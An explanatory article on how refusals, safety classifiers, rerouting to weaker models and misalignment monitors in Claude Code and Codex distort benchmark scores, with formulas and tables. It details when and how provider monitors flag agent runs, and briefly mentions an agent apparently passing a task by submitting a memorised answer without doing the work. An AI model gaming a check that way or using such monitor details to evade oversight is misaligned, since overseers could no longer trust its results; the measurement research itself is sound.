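# Safety filters and refusals as confounds in benchmarks of shipped coding agents

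## What does a shipped coding agent's benchmark score measure?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that uses a large language model to do software work with little supervision. The user describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent repeatedly reads files, writes code, runs commands and checks the results until the job ends. Both companies ship their agents with safeguards meant to keep people from using them for computer break-ins or dangerous biology. A safeguard can halt a job partway or pass it to a different model.

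Researchers test shipped coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program scores automatically. A safeguard that intervenes during the test can lower the resulting percentage even when the underlying AI model could have done the task, so the percentage may not reflect the model's capability alone.

### Model, harness and serving layer

The *model* is the trained neural network. It takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file or run a command by itself.

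The *harness* is the software that turns the model into an agent. It gives the model instructions and a list of tools, runs the commands the model writes, feeds the output back, and repeats this until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or steps. Strictly speaking, "Claude Code" and "Codex" are names of harnesses. Many researchers call the harness a scaffold. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this and uses "evaluation harness" for the separate system that hosts and grades a test, so the meaning of "harness" varies between papers.

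The *serving layer* is the provider's servers, which carry each request from the harness to the model and each reply back. Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers there, which are separate automated checks that label traffic as risky. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) found that these classifiers can end a run before the scoring program gets to it. A *shipped coding agent* is the model, harness and serving layer together, as customers get them.

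A benchmark of such a product tests the whole combination, and changing one part can change the score a lot. Davidovich and colleagues ran twelve models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves through a command line. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, passed 71.9% of its runs in Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build, xAI's harness. That 37-point gap is larger than the 27-point gap between the best and worst of the twelve models in their usual harnesses (83.9% and 56.9%). xAI's Grok 4.5 lost much less in the opposite swap, falling from 82.0% in Grok Build to 76.8% in Codex.

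Other comparisons show smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Each model's pass rate varied by at most 8 points across the harnesses, and with so few tasks, most of those differences could be chance. Cost varied far more, with one harness using about 40 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) per solved task as another. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, which probably narrowed the differences, and none of the three was a vendor's own product. The size of the harness effect therefore depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared.

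The serving layer can even change which model is being tested. When its classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic by default answers with another model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the runs by Davidovich and colleagues, Opus 4.8 served 29.9% of the requests sent to Fable 5. They note that their results for "Claude Fable 5" therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8.

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that coding benchmarks combine model, harness and environment into a single number, although any one of these components can change that number as much as a new generation of models does. They are concerned with engineering rather than safety, but a provider's filters are another such component, one that runs on someone else's servers, where the tester cannot inspect it.

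### Tasks, runs and the success rate

Each Terminal-Bench task consists of a written instruction, a prepared computing environment and a verifier, which is a program that checks the environment after the agent has stopped. One attempt by one agent at one task is a *run*. Davidovich and colleagues tested each agent under three security settings, from an open environment to a tightly restricted one, with three runs per task in each. That makes 267 runs per setting and 801 in all. Their pass rates quoted above come from the open setting, while their counts of safety interventions and rerouted requests cover all three. The *success rate* is the share of the runs in a setting that pass:

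success rate = passing runs ÷ all scored runs

The verifier checks only the end state, so a run that hits its time limit can still pass if the right files are in place. An agent can also pass without doing the work. One task requires the agent to download a dataset and count its tokens, and 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number. In at least one of these runs, the download had failed and the record shows no counting. Davidovich and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the answer.

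The score also depends on which runs are counted. Davidovich and colleagues discarded and repeated a run if the test machine or the provider's connection malfunctioned. If a safeguard ended the run, they kept it as part of the product's behaviour. That rule is defensible, but not all evaluations follow it. Among cybersecurity evaluations, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused runs as failures in its raw score on one of its benchmarks, while *PentestEval* (2025) reruns them and does not count them as failures of capability.

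### One task, three ways to score zero

A *confound* is a factor that affects a test's result but is not what the test is meant to measure, so an observer cannot tell which of the two produced the result. Safeguards are a confound when a test is meant to measure what a model can do.

Take the Terminal-Bench task called vulnerable-secret. It set off more safety interventions than any other task in the study by Davidovich and colleagues, 18 runs in total, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers flagged it. Suppose that an agent scores zero on it. The run could have gone in any of these ways:

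- The agent works on the problem in earnest, tries several approaches, and submits a wrong answer or runs out of time.
- The model declines. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), a test of agents on security challenges, GPT 5.1 Codex Max refused with the same sentence every time: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". An agent that stops there leaves nothing for the verifier to find.
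- The model is willing and is making progress when a classifier in the serving layer flags the traffic and the provider cuts the connection. Codex reconnects and tries again, and after enough cuts it gives up. The model may have been one command away from the answer.

The verifier records the same zero whether the agent refused the task, a safety filter interfered, or the agent tried and failed. Only the last case is evidence of *inability*, meaning failure at a task that the model attempted in earnest and without interference.

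The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed 6,390 records of its own agent tests in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and listed refusals among the quality problems it found. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the institute had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity evaluation. Some models refused outright and ended the test, others stopped engaging with the task, and the institute scored both as failures. If the researchers had not read the records, they might have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

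A finer breakdown of failures doesn't show the effect of refusals unless it counts them separately. Vats and Golev sort failed runs into six classes, including faulty reasoning, timeouts and crashes, but not refusal. Their agents passed between 8% and 17% of runs on security tasks. Nothing suggests that refusals explain these low pass rates, and the two models may rarely refuse, but the six classes would not show it if refusals were the cause.

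Safeguards respond to content, so their interventions are concentrated on certain tasks. All 98 interventions that Davidovich and colleagues recorded fell on 16 of the 89 tasks. The distortion is thus likely to be worst on the security and biology tasks, which a tester would look at to judge whether a model is dangerous. Random errors would matter less, because they would spread over all tasks and roughly cancel out in a comparison.

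### What customers get and what the model can do

A tester may want to measure either of two quantities. One is *product performance*, which is how often the agent, as sold, finishes the job. A company choosing a tool for its programmers wants this figure, and for that purpose a blocked run counts as a failure because the work did not get done and the customer often still pays for the tokens. Davidovich and colleagues left the rerouting of Claude Fable 5 switched on because that is the service an organisation would actually use.

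*Model capability* is what the underlying model can do when no safeguards restrict it. A government that wants to know whether a new model could carry out a cyberattack needs to measure this, because safeguards can fail and people find ways around them. UK AISI therefore ran cyber tests with the safeguards disabled to measure the models' maximum capabilities. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* contrasts these test conditions with those of the public versions.

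Safeguards are part of a product's performance, but they distort measurements of capability, so the same run can be valid for measuring product performance and invalid for measuring capability. Kirgis and colleagues make a parallel point about token budgets. If a benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a budget that stops the agent early makes the measurement wrong. If it is meant to measure one particular configuration, including its budget, the measurement is valid, though how far it generalizes to other settings is an open question.

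A made-up example gives a sense of the stakes. An agent makes 100 runs and passes 40. Safeguards ended 25 of the 60 failures. The product's success rate is 40%. The success rate that the same model and harness would have had without safeguards lies somewhere between 40%, if the model would have failed all 25 anyway, and 65%, if it would have passed them all. Write S for the product's success rate, q for the share of all runs that a safeguard turned into a failure, and C for the unobserved rate without safeguards. Then:

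S ≤ C ≤ S + q

The range holds only if the safeguards did not affect the other runs, for example by silently sending some requests to a weaker model. When q is small, the distinction hardly matters. When a product passes 5% of its runs and safeguards end 90% of them, C could be anything from 5% to 95%, so the tester learns almost nothing about the model from the benchmark.

### Inability claims, and why evaluators test products at all

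The distinction matters most when somebody wants to use a low score as reassurance. Developers sometimes defend the release of a model with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. Safety cases often include an *inability claim*, a claim that the model lacks a given dangerous capability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous if it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm.

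*Safety Cases* (2024) requires a claim that AI systems are too weak to be dangerous to hold even if the developer published them openly and removed every restriction. The supporting evidence is that the systems fail *proxy tasks*, chosen so that a system that cannot do them cannot carry out the real attack either. The systems must still fail after the developer has trained them on those tasks. A provider's filter cannot support such a claim, because the claim must hold with the filter removed.

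That requirement leads to *elicitation*, the effort a tester makes to get a model to show its full ability. It can include better prompts, more tools, several agents working together, or extra training on the task. UK AISI has pointed out that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would get the model to solve more tasks. Under one developer's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, testers should match the resources of the people who might misuse the model.

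By that standard, the commercial products are an obvious place to start. Anyone with a subscription can use Claude Code, so a test in a worse harness tests less than an ordinary customer, let alone a skilled attacker, already has. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark team's own harness and 78% in Claude Code. Corrections to the grading later raised the second figure to 95%. The team was unsure why the scores differed, but one of its guesses was that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, an advantage that outside builders of harnesses cannot easily copy.

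The advantage is not universal. On the same benchmark, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in the team's harness than in Claude Code. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, found no significant difference between the products and its own general-purpose harnesses. When METR resampled its results to gauge the uncertainty, Claude Code beat the simple alternative in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in only 14.5%. METR attributes the result to people mostly using these products interactively, while its tests run unattended. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was there to reply.

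Some evaluators avoid product harnesses altogether. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives two reasons: the harnesses change between releases, so nobody can reproduce a score after an update, and the score reflects the harness's engineering as well as the model. These are good reasons for a leaderboard that compares models. They matter less for a claim that a model cannot do something, because the tester then wants the highest score anyone could get, and it matters little which component produces it. A product harness's score is best used as a minimum. If the tester's own setup scores lower, the tester has under-elicited the model.

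The tuned harness normally comes with the provider's safeguards. A tester who uses Claude Code or Codex to raise the score also gets filters that lower it on security and biology tasks, so the result may reflect the model's ability less accurately than a score from a plain harness with no filters. The filters in the serving layer run on the provider's machines, so removing them requires the provider's cooperation, which most outside testers do not have.

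## How do a product's safeguards stop or reroute a run?

An agent's run is a series of requests. At each step, the harness sends the provider the whole conversation so far, including earlier commands and their output, and gets back the model's reply. Each exchange is called a *turn*, and a hard task can take hundreds.

Safeguards act at several points along this route. The provider checks whether the account may use the model. Classifiers examine the request, the model's internal activity, and the reply. The model itself may decline the request. When a classifier flags a request, the provider either blocks it or passes it to another model. These interventions appear differently in a run's record, and several keep affecting the agent long after the turn that triggered them.

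### Refusals by the model

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, to withhold biological, chemical and cybersecurity content that the company's policies prohibit.

When the model itself writes the refusal, the harness normally receives it as an ordinary answer, with no code marking it as a refusal. If the answer contains no command, the harness may treat the task as finished, and the verifier then scores whatever is in the environment. The harness can continue the conversation instead, but the refusal stays in the history and will probably influence later replies.

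Anthropic gives conflicting accounts of whether the model's own refusals carry the same machine-readable "refusal" code as a classifier's block. *Handle streaming refusals* lists them as standard text responses, but Anthropic writes in a billing guide for Claude Fable 5 that they do carry the code. If the first account is right, a tester who searches the records for that code will miss every refusal by the model itself. It would be sensible to test the search on a few known refusals first.

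A model's refusal threshold can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter threshold and switches it on for accounts it assesses as higher-risk. Under this threshold, Astra is meant to decline most of the dual-use security work (work that serves both attackers and defenders) that it would otherwise accept. Two testers could therefore record different refusal rates for the same model on the same tasks.

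### One model, two products

Anthropic's current design keeps the model unusually separate from its filters. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5 is available to everyone and adds classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and *distillation*, which means using one model's output to train another.

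When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said the two perform effectively the same in sessions where no classifier fires. Since their training is identical, a benchmark gap between them should then come from the safeguards. Most products have no such comparison.

Fable 5's cybersecurity screening has two stages. The first is a *probe*, a detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The results from both stages together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. This design presumably saves computation, because the probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, while the second stage has to run another model.

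Two of Anthropic's choices make benchmark runs likely to trigger its safeguards. It weighted the classifiers' training data toward long agentic tasks, because it considers them the route to widespread abuse, and benchmark runs take the same form. It also designed the blocks to cover dual-use activities, so an exercise on a deliberately vulnerable practice program can trigger them even though it could harm no one. The biology filter is broader still, and at launch Anthropic had Fable 5 hand over most requests related to biology and chemistry, whatever their purpose. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly.

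The design has since spread beyond Fable 5. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also listed safety classifiers on Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Testers now have to account for them even on Anthropic's small models.

### What a blocked request looks like

Harnesses call models through an API, and each reply comes with a status code. An overloaded server returns an error code, but a block by one of Anthropic's classifiers returns code 200, which means success, and a separate field lists the stop reason as "refusal". Another field usually names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", but it can be empty. Anthropic warns developers that monitoring based on error rates doesn't detect these refusals.

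Refusals can be even harder to detect in other Anthropic services. In batch processing, a refused item appears in the results as "succeeded". Anthropic notes that a refused turn in Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, can have the stop reason "end_turn", so a log that keeps only that field won't show the refusal.

The block may come before the model has produced anything, or partway through its reply. Providers usually stream a reply, sending each piece as the model writes it. If a classifier blocks the reply mid-stream, the harness receives only part of an answer, perhaps half a command, and Anthropic tells developers to discard that partial answer.

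Sending the same request to the same model again usually produces another refusal. Later requests in the conversation also fail until the harness changes or removes the turn that caused the block, or clears the history. Clearing the history 80 turns into a task would leave the agent with a half-modified set of files and no memory of having changed them. A single block can therefore end a run if no other model takes over.

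One of Anthropic's refusal categories, "reasoning_extraction", covers prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer, for example in a scratchpad section or a "reasoning" field of a tool call. Harness builders have often included such requests because they used to improve results. A harmless programming task could now fail because of the harness's wording. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the refusal stands. In a comparison of harnesses, such failures would look like poor engineering.

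Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in the biology, frontier-model and reasoning categories. It says this is because it measures few false positives there. The list leaves out cybersecurity, which suggests that the cyber filter catches more harmless requests than the others, although Anthropic publishes no false-positive rates alongside the prices.

### When another model answers

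The harness determines what happens after a safeguard blocks a request. Claude Code switches models automatically by default. The service reruns the blocked request on an Opus model in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model's name, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Constellation Research. Anthropic explains that users can turn this off in Claude Code's settings. In a harness that a tester has built on the plain API, the blocked request fails unless the developer has asked for a fallback. A test of the same model on the same task can therefore end in a refusal in one harness and a weaker model's answer in another.

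Developers who want fallback through the API can let Anthropic choose the replacement model, which varies with the policy area, or choose up to three models themselves. The response includes the name of the model that wrote it, markers where one model's output ends and another's begins, and a list of every attempt. A tester who saves these fields can work out which model did what.

A switch to a less capable model tends to last. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that the conversation stays on that model until the user changes it back, and an unattended benchmark run has no user to do so. The API has a similar mechanism called sticky routing, which sends later requests in a conversation directly to the model that took over, for about an hour. Those later replies carry no handoff marker because no model declined on that turn, so a tester who counts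 only the markers will underestimate how much of the run the weaker model handled. Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort, so the original model may return at any point.

A rerouted run differs from one that the weaker model handles from the start. The replacement inherits the files and commands that the stronger model produced, which may include the hardest part of the solution. If the switch comes in the middle of a streamed reply, the replacement receives the text of the unfinished reply but not the reasoning behind it. Most fallback models also cannot read Fable 5's reasoning from earlier turns, and the API drops it. Such a run could score above or below what Opus would have achieved alone, so relabelling it as an Opus result would not correct the measurement.

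Fallback can also fail. The replacement model has its own safeguards and may block the request too. If that model is overloaded or the account has used up its allowance for it, Anthropic returns the original refusal without attempting the switch. A tester who runs hundreds of tasks in parallel might therefore see more refusals than one who runs them one by one. When an agent launches helper agents, a single turn can produce several refusals, and a fallback setting on the main agent's requests doesn't apply to the helpers' requests.

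### OpenAI's checks and account rules

OpenAI also used rerouting at first. Its *Cyber Safety* describes how the company sent suspicious traffic for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, to the less capable GPT-5.2, and how the request logs showed which model had answered.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI moved to a visible delay. When an automated system flags a request, Codex tells the user that additional safety checks are running. If the response passes, it continues. Otherwise, Codex shows "This content can't be shown". OpenAI may also offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model, but only does so if the user agrees. OpenAI also added classifiers that read the model's activations in this generation, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), so both companies now screen the model's internal activity as well as its input and output text.

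The delay can change a score even when every response passes the checks, because a slowed run may exceed its task's time limit. The log would then show a timeout but no block. If an account has recently sent many risky-looking requests, the product may apply the checks to all of that account's requests for a while, including those unrelated to security or biology. A benchmark's security tasks could therefore slow down the ordinary programming tasks that the tester runs next.

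The API follows different rules from Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when an account's suspicious traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI temporarily withdraws the account's access to the model, and requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy". For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it can also reject individual requests with the same code, sometimes partway through a streamed response.

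This code is much easier to find than a refusal in prose, but the suspension may cover the customer's entire organisation unless the customer labels its end users individually. OpenAI's instructions for appeals refer to a seven-day period. Retrying within the run is pointless once a suspension begins. If that happens after the 200th task of a benchmark, every later task fails regardless of its content, and the score depends on the order of the tasks.

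Approved users get looser filters through Trusted Access for Cyber. Approval for its Daybreak Blue level covers a specific person or service, workspace or project, model and product. A laboratory approved for one product can still meet the standard filters in another, so a test report needs to state exactly what access its runs used.

GPT-6 Astra added another safeguard, a monitor for *misalignment*, which here means acting outside the user's instructions, for example by deleting data unasked. The monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and it can pause or end the conversation. A Codex user may be able to review the action and let the agent continue. Through the API, the task stops and OpenAI does not allow it to resume. In an unattended test, the two outcomes are much the same because nobody is there to approve the action.

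The monitor runs alongside the agent rather than clearing each command before it runs. It may therefore stop a run after the agent has put the right files in place, and a verifier that checks only the end state would still pass that run. Its coverage also depends on the interface, so the same model may be interrupted differently in Codex and in a tester's own harness. OpenAI expects some false alarms and says they can affect tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity and tasks in which an agent runs for a long time.

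### Why long runs are more exposed

A single question gives the filters one opportunity to react, whereas an agent's run gives them one on every turn. Suppose that each request has the same chance p of setting off a flag, independently of the others. One request passes with probability 1 − p, and all n requests of a run pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

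At p = 0.2%, the filter flags an average of one request in 500. A run of 100 requests has an 18% chance of at least one flag, and a run of 300 has a 45% chance. A filter that few chat users notice could therefore disturb a large share of long coding jobs.

Flags have a larger effect when the fallback lasts for the rest of the run. Suppose each request has probability p of setting off a flag, and the first flag sends that request and all later ones to a weaker model. Request number k then reaches the intended model only if none of the first k requests sets off a flag, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. In a run of 100 requests with p = 0.2%, the weaker model handles 9.5 requests on average, compared with 0.2 if each flag affected only its own request.

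Real flags cluster on a few tasks, so they are not independent or equally likely on every task. Suppose each request has a 10% chance of being flagged on 2% of tasks and no chance on the rest. The average is still 0.2% per request. But in runs of 100 requests, almost every run on the risky tasks is flagged and no other run is, so only about 2% of all runs are affected, while the formula gives 18%. For runs of equal length and a given average flag rate, differences in risk between tasks always lower the share of runs with at least one flag, because extra risk adds little on a task that would almost certainly be flagged anyway.

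Davidovich and colleagues recorded interventions on 16 different Terminal-Bench tasks. If the interventions had been distributed randomly across tasks, they would have affected about 60.

Flags also cluster within a run. The harness resends the earlier conversation on every turn, so whatever set off the first flag is still there on the next request, and ten flags in one run may all come from a single command. This clustering is consistent with Anthropic's warning that refusals continue until the harness resets the context.

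On security tasks, the constant-chance formula with p = 0.2% instead underestimates how often safeguards intervene. ExploitBench asks a model to turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into working attacks, with up to 300 turns per attempt. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), while Anthropic's early data for all users showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. A provider's overall rate can therefore be accurate for its customers but a very poor guide to the rate on a particular benchmark.

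Anthropic reports that the flags on ExploitBench came after 27 turns on average. The early turns probably look like ordinary programming, such as reading source code and building the program, and the content becomes recognisable as an attack only later. A tester who checks for filters by sending each task's opening instruction and reading the first reply could easily find nothing, then lose nearly every full run.

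## How much do safeguards lower scores on general coding benchmarks?

Safeguards seem to lower the scores of products that have them by between almost nothing and about five percentage points on general coding benchmarks. The filters are seldom triggered because most of the tasks have nothing to do with security or biology. The estimate is based on an outside study that counted interventions in each run, and on Anthropic's scores for the same model with and without its filters. The outside researchers had no unfiltered model for comparison, and Anthropic ran its comparison itself.

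### Flagged runs on Terminal-Bench

Davidovich and colleagues made 9,612 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 across their twelve pairs of model and harness and three security settings. In 98 runs (1%), a refusal message from the provider reached the harness. The refusal ended 73 of these runs, and 70 of those failed. The other three passed, presumably because the agent had already put the right files in place.

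All 98 flagged runs came from five of the twelve pairs:

| Model and harness | Flagged runs (of 801) | Runs that the flag ended | Flagged runs in the open setting (of 267) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 43 | 18 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 39 | 39 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 2 | 2 | 1 |

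The seven pairs without flags include GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, two weaker OpenAI models that also ran in Codex. OpenAI may screen Sol, its strongest model, more strictly, or Sol's approach to these tasks may look more like an attack.

Four tasks account for just under half of the flagged runs: vulnerable-secret, a protein-design task (12 runs), a task on getting JavaScript past an HTML filter (9) and one on breaking an old cipher called FEAL (9). Every Claude model in the study refused the protein task, so switching between them couldn't help. When Fable 5 was given the task, Opus 4.8 was already answering all the requests in its place, and Opus 4.8 refused too. The task never triggered OpenAI's filter.

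Flagged runs did not increase steadily as the environment became stricter, even though a filter might mistake an agent's repeated attempts at denied actions for an attack. The five pairs had 28 flagged runs in the open setting, 41 in the middle one, where the agent lacks administrator rights, and 29 in the strictest. Only Opus 5's count varied much across settings. It had 20 flagged runs in the middle setting, 12 of them on tasks that require the agent to attempt something it has no permission to do.

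### Codex retried, Claude Code stopped

Codex's retries often worked because OpenAI's filter was inconsistent, stopping some runs of a task and letting identical ones through. Of Sol's 43 flagged runs, 25 resumed and finished, and 23 of those passed. Codex ran out of retries in the other 18, 14 of them after the agent had started work and four before it had used any tools.

The 23 passes out of 25 are a 92% pass rate, higher than Sol's 83.9% over all tasks in the open setting, so Sol could evidently do most of the work that set off the filter. Many of the 18 abandoned runs would therefore probably have passed if they had continued, although the runs that recovered may have been on easier tasks.

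None of the 55 flagged runs in Claude Code recovered. Anthropic returns a refusal as a completed answer, so the harness has no broken connection to repair. In this study, the same filter decision therefore hurt results more in Claude Code than in Codex.

Ordinary customers of Claude Code may lose fewer runs than this. Davidovich and colleagues sent all requests through OpenRouter, a service that relays them to model providers. They set up a fallback for Fable 5 but describe none for Opus 5. A customer who connects Claude Code directly to Anthropic may get an answer from another model in cases where these runs ended. OpenAI's filter may also be looser for customers enrolled in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which the researchers had not joined.

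### The 2.2-point bound

Of the 70 flagged runs that failed, 19 were on tasks that the strictest setting makes impossible, such as installing a program in a directory that the agent cannot write to. Davidovich and colleagues count only the other 51 as possible lost successes. They get a cleaner estimate from the open setting, where nothing rules out a task in advance. Interventions in that setting ended 18 failed runs out of 1,335 across the five pairs. No pair had more than 6 such failures in its 267 runs, so the loss for any pair is at most 6 ÷ 267, or 2.2 percentage points, even if the agent would otherwise have passed all six.

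The published counts imply that both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached this maximum. Two points can affect a close ranking. Opus 5 scored 77.5% in the open setting and Fable 5 scored 79.0%, but with six more passes for Opus 5 and two more for Fable 5, both would score 79.8%. Chance alone could also produce a gap of that size, because three repetitions of the same test often differ by more.

The bound covers only runs ended by a provider's message. The researchers' search for those messages would miss a refusal in the model's own words. An immediate refusal would probably show up as an early stop (a failed run that ends unusually soon for its task). In the open setting, early stops made up 2.4% of runs across all twelve pairs on the 82 tasks that remain solvable in every setting, so such refusals cannot have been common on average. A refusal halfway through a task would be harder to spot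 among the wrong solutions.

For Fable 5, the bound leaves out most of what the safeguards did. Opus 4.8 gave at least one answer in 27.6% of Fable 5's 801 runs. It handled 12.9% of the runs from start to finish and shared another 14.7% with Fable 5. In these runs the agent kept working and usually received no refusal message, so the count of 98 includes very few of them. Fable 5 attempted each task nine times, so its rerouted runs must have involved at least 25 tasks, whereas visible refusals affected only 16 tasks across all five pairs.

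Some of the rerouted runs passed, and Fable 5 might have failed some of the others anyway. Measuring how much the filters lowered the score would require a version of Fable 5 without them, which outside researchers could not buy.

### The same model without its filters

Anthropic does have such a version, Claude Mythos 5, and its system cards give scores for both on several coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Mythos (filters lifted) | Fable (as customers get it) | Gap in points |
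|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, version 5 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro, version 5 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, version 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5 | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

In both SWE-bench tests, an agent has to fix problems from real software projects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that engineers have checked, and SWE-bench Pro has harder ones that require changes to several files. With five runs per problem, Verified gives 2,500 runs per model, but a gap of half a point could still easily be due to chance.

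Anthropic does not report how often the filters were triggered on SWE-bench, but frequent rerouting would probably have lowered scores noticeably. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, about 11 points below Mythos 5. Fable 5 scored only 0.3 points below Mythos 5, whereas the gap would have been about 1.1 points if Opus 4.8 had handled one in ten of Fable 5's runs, on problems of average difficulty.

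Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes security and biology tasks alongside ordinary ones, and the filters triggered far more often. In 20.9% of Fable 5's runs, a filter flagged the run and Opus 4.8 handled the rest. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5 therefore lost 3.7 points of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8, or 70%, even though only about a fifth of its runs switched models.

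Because the two versions share the same weights, comparing them is a cleaner test than any comparison between different models. But if training has taught the model to refuse a task, both versions will refuse it, and the comparison will show no gap. Detecting that loss requires a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse.

Anthropic also chose which paired scores to publish, and outsiders cannot rerun the unfiltered half without access to Mythos 5. In the June test, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 in mini-SWE-agent instead of the shipped harness. It had found this open-source harness less prone to timeouts than the one it used before. The difference in harness may partly explain why Opus 4.8 took part in 20.9% of Fable 5's runs in that test but 27.6% of its runs in tests by Davidovich and colleagues, who used Claude Code and also counted runs in restricted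 environments.

### The loss per affected run

The 3.7-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is an average over all runs, including the four-fifths that no filter touched. Write G for the gap, f for the share of runs with a fallback, d for the average loss on those runs, and e for the average difference between the two versions on all other runs. Then:

G = f × d + (1 − f) × e

If the other runs are unchanged, e is zero, and the loss per affected run is

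d = G ÷ f = 3.7 ÷ 0.209 ≈ 18 points

Mythos 5 made 445 runs, five per task. If Fable 5 made the same number, Opus 4.8 took over in about 93 of them, and 16 or 17 of those runs failed but would have passed with Mythos 5.

With identical weights, e is plausibly zero, and a test outside coding supports this assumption. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) gave Fable 5 the same reasoning questions with and without fallback. Replacing Fable 5's refusals in the run without fallback with Opus 4.8's answers gave an accuracy of 0.91. With fallback, Fable 5 scored 0.92, a difference of one question, so fallback had no noticeable effect on the rest of the test.

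Individual answers were much less stable. Given the same prompt some hours later, Fable 5 repeated its earlier answer only 86% of the time. Such changes mostly cancel out over a whole benchmark, but not completely, so e will rarely be exactly zero. The result for d is sensitive to e. If Mythos 5 by chance scored one point higher on the untouched runs, the loss per affected run would fall from 18 points to 14, and if it scored one point lower, the loss would rise to almost 22.

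The chance error in the gap depends on how much scores vary between repetitions. If every run had the same independent chance of passing, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance error) would be about 2.3 points, and the true gap could be zero. That overstates the noise, because an agent passes some tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. In the open setting of the study by Davidovich and colleagues, a pair's score typically varied by a little over 2 points from one repetition of the 89 tasks to the next. If Anthropic's runs varied as much, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.5 points. The 95% range would then be about 1 to 6.5 points for the gap and about 4 to 31 points for the loss per affected run. The safeguards very probably lowered the score, but the estimate of 18 points lost per affected run is rough.

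The figure is also surprisingly high. If the flagged tasks were typical of the benchmark, handing them to Opus 4.8 should lower the score on them by about 5 points, the difference between the two models' overall scores. The figure is probably higher partly because the filters flag the tasks on which the stronger model has its biggest lead, since Anthropic built the filters to withhold its most advanced security and biology skills. Opus 4.8 may also do worse when it takes over a half-finished task, and its own safeguards may block the task. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

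Davidovich and colleagues found a fallback in 27.6% of Fable 5's runs. Applying the 18-point figure to those runs gives a loss of about 5 points, more than twice the 2.2-point bound. Because the 18-point figure is uncertain, the loss could be anywhere from 1 to 9 points, and their harness and settings differed from Anthropic's. Still, for a product that reroutes requests, counting only the runs that ended in a refusal probably misses most of the loss.

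### Newer models and harder tasks

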